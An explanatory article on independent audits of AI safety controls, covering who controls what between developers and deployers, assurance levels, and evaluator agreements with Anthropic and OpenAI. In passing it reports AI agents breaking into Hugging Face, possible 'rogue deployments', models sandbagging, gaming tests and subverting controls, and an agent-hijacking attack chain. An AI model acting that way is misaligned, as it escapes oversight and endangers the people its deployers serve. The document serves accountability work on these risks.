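# Independent assurance of AI safety controls at deployers' sites, and what audits of AI developers can show about them

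## Developers, deployers and the controls between them

Independent assurance of AI safety controls means that outside examiners check the measures companies rely on to keep an AI model from doing harm. So far they have mostly examined developers, the companies that train models and decide on their release. In September 2026, executives of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House document containing a voluntary pledge to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The same models are also used by deployers, the hospitals, banks, software firms and other organisations that use a model in their own work or products. Each deployer chooses its own instructions, data, tools and checks. Whether a good finding about the developer also applies to the deployer depends on who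 controls what, which is easiest to see by following a single request.

### One request, from the ward to the model and back

Suppose a hospital has built an assistant for its doctors on Claude, a family of AI models developed by Anthropic. It buys access through Amazon Bedrock, a service in which Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs several developers' models for its customers. The hospital is hypothetical, but AWS does offer Claude this way. A doctor asks the assistant to draft a patient's discharge letter and renew the patient's prescription for a blood thinner.

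Up to this point the hospital controls everything, including which staff may log in, what they may paste into the assistant and who monitors them. In *Describe the shared responsibility model*, Microsoft, which sells comparable services, divides an AI application into three layers (platform, application and usage) and assigns responsibility for each to whoever carries out its tasks. The usage layer covers what staff type and the organisation's acceptable use policy and oversight.

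The hospital's software then puts a system prompt in front of the doctor's sentence. This is a set of standing instructions that the deployer writes and the doctor normally never sees. The software also fetches the patient's record and attaches a list of tools, which are operations that the model may request, such as creating a prescription. The hospital, or a firm it has hired, chooses all of this. Anthropic calls such companies "operators". They must agree to its usage policies, and by doing so they take on responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms. Anthropic also notes that operators often do not watch conversations as they happen. ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, expects firms that build on someone else's model to set up content filtering, usage monitoring and audit logging themselves.

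The request then reaches Bedrock. After a developer delivers a model, AWS copies the software into accounts that only AWS operates, according to AWS's *Data protection*. The developer cannot enter those accounts, so it has no access to Bedrock's logs or to what customers send and receive. Anthropic, which trained the model that answers the doctor, therefore cannot see the doctor's request or the model's answer.

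AWS monitors for misuse instead. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps traffic from most OpenAI models on Bedrock for up to 30 days if a classifier (a program that sorts text into acceptable and suspect) flags it. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS generally keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may read what the classifier flags. Neither developer receives any of this traffic. AWS also holds customers responsible for what goes into the service and what they generate with it.

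These arrangements can change within months, so a statement about who sees a request needs a date. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), customers who wanted Fable 5 on Bedrock in June 2026 had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days with human review. AWS has since taken over the review and says that it shares no content with developers.

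Next is the model itself, which the developer shaped mostly during training. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a small set of hard rules that nobody downstream can override and a larger set of defaults that customers and users can change. (OpenAI calls the customers who build on its models "developers"; in the terms used above they are deployers.) The model's behaviour therefore depends partly on the deployer's system prompt. OpenAI adds that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction, and that it rarely has information about the safeguards outside it. A model in the hospital's assistant may be unable to tell whether a pharmacist will check the prescription.

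The output returns by the same route as the request. It contains a letter and, in a fixed format, a request to use the prescription tool. The hospital's software, not the model, accesses the pharmacy system, either immediately or after the doctor presses a button to approve.

The hospital also decides whether to keep a record of all this. Bedrock can log prompts and outputs for the customer, but the customer has to switch logging on. Anthropic recommends a rolling log of at least 30 days so that customers can investigate misuse. Switching logging on doesn't give AWS or Anthropic any access to the content.

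### Controls and configuration

Some of the safeguards along this route belong to the developer, and they are of two kinds. A *release control* is a rule or process by which the developer decides whether, when and in what form to make a model available. In an example from NPR, the developer may postpone a release if tests show that the model lies or does things nobody assigned to it. An *access control* determines who may use a model or a capability, and with which safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) mentions systems with fewer guardrails that developers give only to certain customers.

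A *deployment-level control* is a safeguard that acts where the model is used. Examples are the doctor's approval of the prescription, a filter on the text the assistant may show, and a permission that lets the model read patient records but not alter them.

The *configuration* is the full set of choices under which a model runs at one site: its version, instructions, tools, data sources, filters, data retention, logging and human oversight. A second hospital might use the same model but give it no tools. If the model gets a dose wrong there, the error appears in a draft letter, where a doctor may or may not catch it. In the first hospital, without the approval step, the same error leads to a wrong prescription. The developer made one release decision for both hospitals and offered them the same terms of access.

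One mechanism can belong to several parties at once. On Bedrock, for example, a developer's access control takes effect through a customer's data retention setting, and AWS enforces it. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the customer picks a retention mode on a scale that starts at "none". Under this mode, known as zero data retention, neither the developer nor AWS keeps the customer's prompts and outputs after processing them. Anthropic, however, makes human review a condition of access to Fable 5 and its successors. If the hospital has chosen "none" for privacy reasons, Bedrock rejects its requests to those models unless AWS and Anthropic have approved an exception.

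Retention settings can also vary within a single hospital. The retention mode applies separately in each Region, AWS's term for a geographic group of data centres, and each model's default applies in any Region the customer has not configured. On some access routes, a single project can have a different mode from the rest of the account. Two departments could therefore run the same model under different retention rules without either noticing.

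### What assurance consists of

Assurance is an independent party's conclusion, based on evidence, that gives other people a stated degree of confidence in a claim. A salesperson's promise that a system is safe does not meet this definition, and neither does a consultant's list of improvements. Accountants have developed the idea most fully. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), is the general standard for assurance engagements outside ordinary financial audits. The IAASB did not write it for AI, and the people who test AI models are often not accountants and may follow no common standard, but the distinctions it draws are clear and apply well to AI.

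Assurance starts with a claim that somebody could check, such as "No prescription reaches the pharmacy system before a doctor has approved it", rather than "Our assistant is safe".

The examiner then needs criteria, or benchmarks to measure against. The IAASB says they should be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Completeness is probably the hardest of these to achieve for AI. If a criterion covers the number of approvals but not whether the doctor could see the dose when approving, it omits something that would matter to anyone relying on the result.

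An examiner's direct observations are generally more reliable evidence than what people tell the examiner, and a record made at the time is more reliable than a later recollection. Watching the software hold back an unapproved prescription is therefore stronger evidence than being told by the IT manager that it does.

The examiner must be independent. IAASB describes a relationship among three parties: the practitioner who examines, the party responsible for what is examined, and the intended users of the report. The responsible party may be one of those users but never the only one. For the hospital's assistant, the other users might be its board, its insurer or a regulator. They get a written report, which must convey how sure the examiner is.

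The standard allows two levels of assurance. For *reasonable assurance*, the examiner reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states a direct opinion, such as "in our opinion, the approval step operated as described". For *limited assurance*, the examiner does less work, accepts a higher risk and states the conclusion in a negative form, such as "nothing came to our attention that suggests the claim is wrong". Readers easily confuse the two. Limited assurance also covers a wide range, from just above the point where a reader's confidence rises by a "clearly more than inconsequential" amount to just below reasonable assurance. Two limited assurance reports with almost identical wording can therefore be based on very different amounts of testing.

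Even reasonable assurance falls short of certainty, because examiners test samples, internal controls have limits of their own, and much of the evidence is what IAASB calls "persuasive rather than conclusive". A higher degree of assurance also cannot make up for badly chosen criteria, since criteria that are unsuitable for one degree are unsuitable for the other.

### Existence, design and operation

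"The hospital has human approval for prescriptions" can mean at least three things: the control has been designed, it has been implemented, or it is operating. Examiners treat these as separate, and so does *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), published by GAO, the US government's audit office.

The weakest meaning is that the control exists. The software has an approval button and does not proceed until somebody presses it. An examiner can confirm this in an afternoon.

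A control is well designed if it would achieve its purpose when people use it as intended. If the approval screen shows the name of the drug but not the dose, the control exists but is badly designed, because doctors could use it as intended for years and still let every wrong dose through.

*Operating effectiveness*, the most demanding of the three, means that the control worked as designed throughout a period. To test it, an examiner might draw a sample of the prescriptions that the assistant sent between January and June and compare the time of each approval with the time of sending. The examiner might find that the approval service was down one weekend in March and a technician let the orders pass without it, or that a clerk on one ward was approving orders under a doctor's login. For controls that depend on people, IAASB expects the examiner to consider whether those people had the competence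 and authority for the job.

The IAASB distinguishes two types of report on service organisations, which are companies that run a process on behalf of others. A type 1 report covers the description of the system and the design of its controls as at a given date. A type 2 report also covers how the controls operated over a period. The board says that good design does not by itself give any assurance that the controls achieved anything, so a type 1 report leaves that question open.

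This makes logging important in AI deployments. An examiner can judge the design of the approval step at any time, but needs records to judge how it operated over the past six months. If the hospital never switched its logging on, or deletes everything after 30 days, much of the evidence may be gone. The hospital made that choice before any examiner arrived, quite possibly for good privacy reasons.

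A finding of operating effectiveness also covers only a past period, and the examiner ordinarily offers no conclusion about whether the process will keep working afterwards. That gap may be tolerable for payroll software, but AI systems change faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as models, the software around them and user behaviour change. *Configuration drift* is a change in a deployer's settings after an assessment that can make the assessment's conclusion untrue.

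### From the developer to the hospital

A *developer-level audit* is an independent examination of a developer's models, controls and practices, using non-public information. A *deployment-level assessment* is an independent examination of one deployed system in its own configuration and setting. Brundage and colleagues argue for audits of developers and deliberately exclude companies that only deploy what others have built. They reason that developers control the basic nature of a model's capabilities and behaviour, so an improvement there reaches a great many applications at once. They also argue that an audit of a deployer would be fully credible only if someone had audited the underlying model too.

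That seems right, and it means that anyone assessing the hospital's assistant needs to know something about the model inside it. It does not follow that an audit of the developer can replace an assessment of the hospital. Brundage and colleagues do not claim that it can, and they expect high-risk settings to need deployment-level assessments as well. Similarly, the IAASB allows a service organisation to describe its system in a way that meets the common needs of many customers, which may leave out details that one customer might consider important in its own environment. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to get test results that reveal much beyond the settings tested.

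Suppose an auditor concludes, with reasonable assurance, that a developer's release and access controls operated effectively from January to June. In March, a hospital connected the developer's model to its prescription system. In April, a bank began using the same model to answer customers' questions about loans, with instructions the bank wrote itself and a filter it had loosened after complaints. The auditor examined neither configuration. If the developer's controls worked, what can we conclude about how well the hospital's patients and the bank's customers were protected?

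## What an audit of an AI developer examines and can conclude

The hospital and the bank can learn something about the model they share from a clean audit of the developer, but very little about whether they are using it safely. How much they learn about the model depends on what the auditor saw, how much time the auditor had, and how much influence the developer had over the report. Audits of AI developers vary enormously in these respects, so this section begins with what a thorough one would involve.

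### An audit, step by step

Suppose a developer claims, "From January to June we released no model until it had passed our tests for help with biological weapons, and only customers we had vetted could use the version with fewer guardrails." The first half describes a release control and the second an access control. The developer and the numbers below are invented, but the steps follow the process Brundage and colleagues propose.

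The auditor and the developer start with a contract that fixes the scope. The auditor also needs criteria, such as what score counts as a pass and what vetting a customer involves. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring a developer against its own policies, the applicable regulations and good practice in the industry, but they concede that no universally accepted and sufficiently detailed set of criteria exists yet. An auditor can therefore often determine whether a developer kept its own rules, but has much less basis for judging whether the rules were strict enough. Ideally, the auditor writes down the tests and pass marks before seeing any results, so that nobody can change them afterwards.

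An audit also depends on what the auditor can access. Black-box access lets the auditor send the model questions and read its answers, as an ordinary customer can. This isn't enough to check half of the claim above, because a model's answers don't reveal who approved its release or when. The auditor needs the release checklists, the test results and the list of customers who could use the special version. White-box access is the fullest kind and covers the model's internals, including its weights, the numbers produced by training that determine what the model does. Grey-box access lies between black-box and white-box access.

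Developers worry about leaks, so the auditor may have to work on the developer's premises or on a monitored laptop. The auditor should also keep its tests secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model to pass them. If the developer refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count that against the developer, as financial auditors do.

Access to a developer's documents is of little use to examiners who don't have time to read them. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, investigated with a researcher from another nonprofit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site and eventually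 six. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated as significantly worse than that of human researchers.

Next the auditor samples decisions and logs. Suppose the developer released fourteen model versions in the six months. The auditor should start with the versions that ran on the developer's servers and look for each one's checklist, because starting with the folder of checklists would miss any version released without one. To test the access control, the auditor takes forty accounts that used the less guarded version and traces each one back to an approval. If three have no approval, or received it a week after they first used the model, the control did not work as designed, even if the written policy is good.

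This trail ends at the bank's account, so it can show that the bank was entitled to use a model and did use it, but not what the bank's software did with the model's answers.

The auditor also repeats some of the developer's tests and adds others that the developer has never seen. The auditor has to decide whether to leave the safeguards on during testing. Testing without them gives an idea of the worst the model could do. METR (2026) reports that for its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it received both the final version and a "railfree" one, along with the raw text in which the model reasons before it answers. In August, OpenAI (2026) pointed out that some cybersecurity evaluations deliberately lower the safeguards, and that models do not ordinarily behave that way in its public products.

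A deployer who reads the results needs to know whether the model was tested with its safeguards on or off. If the model can't help with a cyberattack even with its safeguards off, the result is fairly reassuring for every customer, although extra tools or further training might still add the ability. If the model could help but a filter blocks it, the result is reassuring only for customers who have the same filter. The auditor must also confirm that the tested model is the one customers receive, for instance by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the two.

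Interviews can reveal where a company's actual decisions differ from the process its documents describe. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. In the invented audit, an engineer might mention a "preview" that her team gave to a business partner in March. Nobody had thought of it as a release, so it had no checklist and was not on the list of fourteen.

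Finally, the auditor drafts the report, and the developer may correct factual errors in it. The final record should include the developer's objections and how the auditor dealt with them. Brundage and colleagues want the report to give the scope, level of assurance, conclusions and reasoning, as well as anything the auditor left out and why. The developer's board would get the full text. The public, including the hospital, would get a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. The hospital should probably look first at what the auditor left out.

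### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spent three weeks sending questions to a model and one who spent a year inside the company can both report that they found no problem. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The table simplifies their description. Each level includes the access of the levels before it. "Red-teaming" means attacking a system as an adversary would.

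| Level | Duration | Access | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with safety filters on or off; some internal documents about the audited system; written statements by the company | The auditor's own tests for dangerous capabilities; limited red-teaming; document review; interviews with key staff about governance |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of decisions, incidents and computing use; staff from several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's tests; extensive red-teaming; checking for models that underperform on purpose; matching the audited model to the deployed one; comparing practice with policy |
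| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any system, process or decision; internal communications about safety | Continuous automated monitoring of models, deployments and computing use; reviewing major decisions as the company makes them |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Logs that reveal tampering; training data, weights and deployment configurations; facilities at short notice | Several independent teams; hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers |

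At AAL-1, the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. Such an audit can find a dangerous capability that shows up in standard tests, or an obvious gap in the paperwork, but it can't detect whether people do what the paperwork says. The word "limited" is also easy to confuse with the accounting term "limited assurance". Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that an AAL-1 engagement would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

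Checking the invented developer's claim therefore requires at least AAL-2, where the auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. One of the paper's example conclusions for this level is that the company followed its release procedure for a particular deployment. An AAL-2 audit can uncover sloppiness and cherry-picked test results. It will probably miss problems outside the sample examined, and the auditor assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving them. An AAL-3 audit would catch most concealment. AAL-4 uses methods from the verification of arms control treaties and should remain reliable even if the company has the means and the will to cheat.

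The paper, published in January 2026, describes AAL-1 as achievable immediately and projects that AAL-2 would be achievable by the middle of the year. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if investment began soon. The paper gives very uncertain cost estimates of $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, possibly $1 million or more for an AAL-2 audit, and potentially several million a year for the upper levels. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers near the frontier and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

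Higher levels give an auditor more access to the developer's business but not to the customer's. Even the "deployment configurations" that AAL-4 opens to inspection are presumably those on the developer's own systems. An AAL-4 auditor could know about every training run without knowing whether the hospital's software waits for a doctor before it sends a prescription.

### How a correct audit can mislead

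An audit can be accurate about what it examined and still mislead readers. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part of something, or a simplified version of it, as the whole. Two of the four kinds they describe matter especially to deployers.

The first is *portfolio blindness*, in which the auditor examines the most visible or best-behaved system and misses a riskier one. A developer rarely has just one model. It may have previews for partners, internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, versions with extra training for particular customers, and copies moved to data centres that customers control. An auditor may correctly find that the flagship product is well controlled, but that finding will mislead anyone who uses a different system. A hospital that reads "the developer passed its audit" should ask whether the audit covered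 the version it uses.

The second error is *configuration drift*. An auditor makes it by testing one set-up, perhaps a trial version that the company prepared for the purpose, and assuming that the live system matches it and will stay the same. Brundage and colleagues apply the term to the developer's own systems, not to changes that customers make. A model's behaviour depends on its whole configuration, including its memory and the thresholds at which monitoring raises an alarm. Switching on one tool, relaxing one filter or sending some users' requests to a different model at certain times of day can change the risk materially.

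The paper's remedy is to attach conditions to audit conclusions, which lapse when the conditions no longer hold. An auditor might certify a particular version with particular safety settings, and automated monitoring would then report any changes. There is no agreement yet on how large a change should require a new audit. A more basic problem for deployers is that the customer controls many of these settings. When the bank loosened its filter after complaints, nothing changed at the developer, so an auditor with a live feed from the developer's systems would have seen no reason to withdraw the certification.

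In the third kind of error, each component is safe by itself but the combination is not. A model may refuse a harmful request in a chat but carry it out in pieces when software lets it make a long chain of tool calls. Conversely, strong controls can keep risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies. A deployer could face the same problem if the hospital's model calculates doses correctly from weights in kilograms, the pharmacy system correctly fills every order it receives, and one ward records weights in pounds. Both components would pass their own tests, but patients on that ward would get more than twice the right dose.

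The last kind concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave the stored weights exposed, and a thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the developer's safeguards. This affects the hospital less directly than it affects the people the thief might harm.

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company rather than single models. That makes sense for judging how safely the company operates. But the company is only one part of the system that affects the hospital's patients, so concluding that the prescription system is well run because the developer is well run repeats the abstraction error on a larger scale.

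### The case for starting with the developer

It can still make sense to begin with developers, mainly because one improvement there reaches many applications. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes an example. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, red-teamed ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. CAISI first thought that attackers could not exploit them, but it then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent and produced an attack that worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have taken control of the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. Few customers could have found these flaws on their own, and one repair by OpenAI protects all of them.

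Shared audits also save money. Without them, every hospital that wants to check a model has to find its own experts, and most have none. Brundage and colleagues expect insurers to offer better terms to businesses that build on audited models, and hope that audits will help customers show that they took reasonable care. That hope seems justified for the choice of model, but it is hard to see how an audit of the developer would defend the hospital's separate decision to let the model order drugs.

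The other argument is that an audit of a deployer depends on an audit of the model's developer. Some models might behave better when they recognise a test. If the hospital's model did so, a week of flawless trial prescriptions would prove little, and the hospital would have no way to find out. An auditor with access to the model's internals might be able to detect it. The developer's audit does not depend on the hospital's in the same way, because an auditor can establish whether the developer followed its release procedure without visiting the hospital.

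For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues leave deployers to separate assessments, but the line between deployer and developer is not always clear. They define a developer to include anyone who significantly extends what a model can do, whether by further training or by adding important features such as tool use. The hospital, with its one connection to the pharmacy, is presumably still a deployer, but a software firm that builds an elaborate agent on somebody else's model might count as a developer even if it has never trained a model.

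### Practice in late 2026

At the end of 2025, outside assessments fell well short of this ideal. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users and concentrated on models, paying comparatively little attention to safeguards on the developer's platform or to how the company was run. Much changed in the autumn of 2026, at least formally.

The broadest commitment is the Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, the White House document mentioned earlier. In it, the companies pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI describes its own commitment as "independent assessments of our safety controls" in a post quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. These descriptions refer to the developer's controls and do not mention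 customers' sites. They also do not specify how much access auditors get or give them a right to publish.

METR gave more detail on 14 October, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Mother Jones reports that METR also wants access to code and infrastructure, including training code, like that of an employee who studies similar questions. The auditor would study the worst that a developer's AI agents might plausibly do, particularly misalignment, which means that a model acts against its developer's intentions. METR had unreleased models in mind. Its proposal would bring an auditor much closer to a developer's researchers, but it doesn't provide for visits to customers.

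#### Anthropic's three tiers

A day later, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions about risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

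METR still can't see the model's architecture, legally privileged information or customer data. Withholding customer data protects customers such as the hospital, but it also limits what METR can find out about deployment. METR may be able to establish that Anthropic followed its own rules when it gave a customer access, but it can't read the customer's conversations to see what happened next. Anthropic couldn't show METR conversations from customers on Bedrock anyway, because AWS no longer shares that traffic with Anthropic.

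METR's access is the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar rights to publish. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval before they publish anything. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations and adversarial testing. Anthropic's evaluators can therefore differ greatly in how free they are to report bad news.

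That freedom mattered in May, when METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR did not think that Anthropic's report adequately supported this conclusion. The conclusion could still be true, but readers of Anthropic's report alone would not have known that the argument for it was weak. A month later, OpenAI's communications and legal team required review and approval of METR's post on its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, as METR disclosed at the top. A favourable finding under such terms is weaker evidence, because readers can't tell what an unfavourable one would have looked like after the company's review.

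#### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". The terms are much narrower than that, judging by the long extracts from the announcements in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi.

Apollo Research will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developer's controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it has occurred during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, Apollo will have access to selected models, training data and monitoring systems, and to researchers who can explain them. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because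 a finding is unfavourable.

The rules on talking to staff are tighter. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. This is better than saying nothing, but interviews are most useful where the documents are incomplete, and there Apollo may have no other way to establish what it was told. OpenAI replies that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

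METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding some results and not others. It can sample versions of the model from different points in the run, as well as records of training, testing and monitoring. Within those limits, it sets its own priorities. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is smaller than METR proposed in October. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring still depends on an agreement about its scope. The published extracts detail what METR may see but do not set out what it may publish.

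Transluce has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI uses to check its models' alignment after the main phase of training. It will have access to selected models, the tests and their results, and documents on OpenAI's safety arguments. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI and Transluce intend to do about eight more weeks of work in early 2027, which would include examining how test results inform decisions to release a model. That part of the programme would be closest to the audit of a release control described above.

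Goodfire studies what goes on inside models, and will use its methods to monitor training and correct unwanted behaviour. It will publish some of its findings, but OpenAI says the main audience is its own researchers. This work is closer to engineering help than to assurance, which is meant to benefit people outside the company being examined.

OpenAI says the first assessments concern models "during training and internal use". None of the four covers customers' sites. As thezvi points out, none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments either, though a customer might have assumed that an independent assessment would do at least that. Mother Jones argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say on so much of the content. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but the restrictions the magazine lists come largely from the organisations'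 own announcements.

It makes sense to start with training and internal use, because developers' own agents caused the Hugging Face attack and earlier work had already raised the concern. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that they could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without people's knowledge, but could not have made them very robust. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. This work tested real controls under pressure, which is more than many audits do, but it did not test the controls between the model and the hospital's patients.

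Developers still choose who examines them. Reuters reports that experts see this as a threat to independence, and that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Even an honest evaluator may hesitate to publish a harsh report if next year's access depends on the developer's goodwill. Brundage and colleagues want to replace the arrangement in which a company pays its own auditor. They cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients.

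#### What state laws ask for

Legislators could make some of these choices instead of developers, but the law would need to set standards for auditors to measure against. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues compared the risks they want audits to address with those in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on the most advanced AI. They judged that the laws covered information security fully, deliberate misuse and unintended behaviour in part, and harms such as emotional dependence on AI not at all.

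The paper also found few substantive standards in the regulations of the time, which generally required companies to have some kind of safety policy but varied by jurisdiction in how detailed it had to be. An auditor who checks compliance with such a rule is largely checking a developer against a document the developer wrote. If the document doesn't cover how hospitals set up the model, a finding of full compliance won't cover it either. Legally requiring developers to hire auditors would make audits more common, but it wouldn't change this unless the law also specified what an audit had to cover.

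### Conclusions an audit can and cannot support

If the invented developer passed an AAL-2 audit of its release and access controls, the auditor could reasonably report conclusions such as these:

- Every release in the auditor's sample had passed the tests that the developer's policy required, and the right people had approved it beforehand.
- Every sampled account that used the less guarded version belonged to a customer whom the developer had already vetted.
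- The developer's published test results are accurate, as far as the auditor could tell by repeating a sample of them.
- With its standard safeguards on, this version of the model refused nearly all of the auditor's harmful requests in the weeks of the test.
- The model that the auditor tested was the one that the developer was supplying at the time.

The auditor could also report the opposite of any of these, or find that the developer's evidence doesn't justify its claim.

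The same audit would not support the following conclusions, and neither would a deeper audit that stayed within the developer's walls:

- The hospital's software never sends a prescription before a doctor has approved it.
- The bank's filter still stops what the developer's standard filter would stop.
- The vetted customers used the less guarded version only for the purposes they had declared.
- The model is safe with tools, data or instructions that the auditor never saw.
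- A customer that changed its settings in July is as well protected as it was in June.

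## Which safety controls depend on the customer's settings and access route

The developer's auditor could not vouch for the hospital's approval step or the bank's filter, because the hospital and the bank run those themselves. The developer runs other controls wherever customers use the model, and for a few, who runs them depends on how the customer accesses the model. To find out how much of a developer's clean audit still applies on its wards, a hospital can ask who sets each control, what the default is, whether the hospital can change it, and whether an auditor at the developer could see the hospital's setting.

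### Controls that stay mostly with the developer

Release gating is the simplest case. The developer decides whether to release a model, the default is not to, and no customer can change that. OpenAI's post *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it reaches outsiders. OpenAI cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back. An auditor inside the company could check these reviews.

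The customer still picks among the models the developer has released. OpenAI's documentation on customer data lists GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old, alongside GPT-6 Astra. A bank that never updates its software could therefore be running a model OpenAI released under much older rules. OpenAI's billing records would presumably show this, at least for customers who buy from OpenAI directly.

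Identity checks and trusted-access programmes are access controls. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. Fable is generally available, but Anthropic offers Mythos only through trusted-access programmes, with safeguards meant to support work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Customers get Fable by default and can't give themselves access to Mythos, so an auditor at Anthropic could check whether each account with Mythos access was approved.

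A developer cannot easily tell who is using an account, because it approves an organisation, which then issues logins and access keys to its own staff and software. If a bank lends its key to a contractor, the developer will see nothing wrong in its records.

Trained refusals also come from the developer. Every customer gets them by default, and a customer who only sends requests to the model can't edit them. But developers such as OpenAI let customers adjust many of the model's defaults through a system prompt, which can change much of what it agrees to do. A hospital might instruct the model to discuss drug doses more openly than it would with the public. The auditor can test the standard model's refusals thoroughly, but needs the hospital's instructions to know what the model will refuse there.

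A rate limit caps how many requests an account can send in a given period. Its main purpose is to share out computing capacity, but it also slows down anyone who tries thousands of phrasings to find one that gets past a safeguard. The seller of the access sets the limit, and customers usually have to ask for a higher one. The seller's records show the limit for the whole account, but not whether the bank has set a lower limit for each of its own users. Without a limit per user, one abusive user can go unnoticed in a large account's traffic.

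### Filters and exemptions

Input and output classifiers screen the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. The developer or cloud provider usually runs some, and the customer can add more. OpenAI's API (application programming interface, the channel through which a customer's software sends requests to a model) includes a moderation service that customers can use for this. The bank's software has to call that service and act on the result. OpenAI keeps no content from these calls, so its auditor could hardly establish afterwards what the bank had screened, let alone what the bank's software did with text the service flagged.

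Cloud providers also offer filters whose strictness the customer can choose. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure service blocked text of medium or high severity by default in categories such as violence and self-harm. Customers could adjust the threshold themselves but needed Microsoft's approval to switch the filters off. Google let customers of its Gemini models set a threshold for each category, but kept a few protections that nobody could remove. Amazon Bedrock's Guardrails filters took effect only when a customer created a guardrail and applied it to requests. Providers often change these defaults and rules, so anyone assessing a site needs the current ones.

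An exemption is easy to miss because it changes the default for only one customer, and an auditor who tests the standard service gets the standard filter. To find exemptions, the auditor needs the list of approved customers from whoever granted the approvals. If Microsoft had let the bank switch off a filter on Azure, an auditor inside OpenAI would probably have no record of it.

### Monitoring and retention

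Account-level misuse monitoring looks for patterns in an account's activity over time, so someone has to keep a record of that activity. By default, OpenAI logs nearly all use of its API and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect somebody from harm. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier results.

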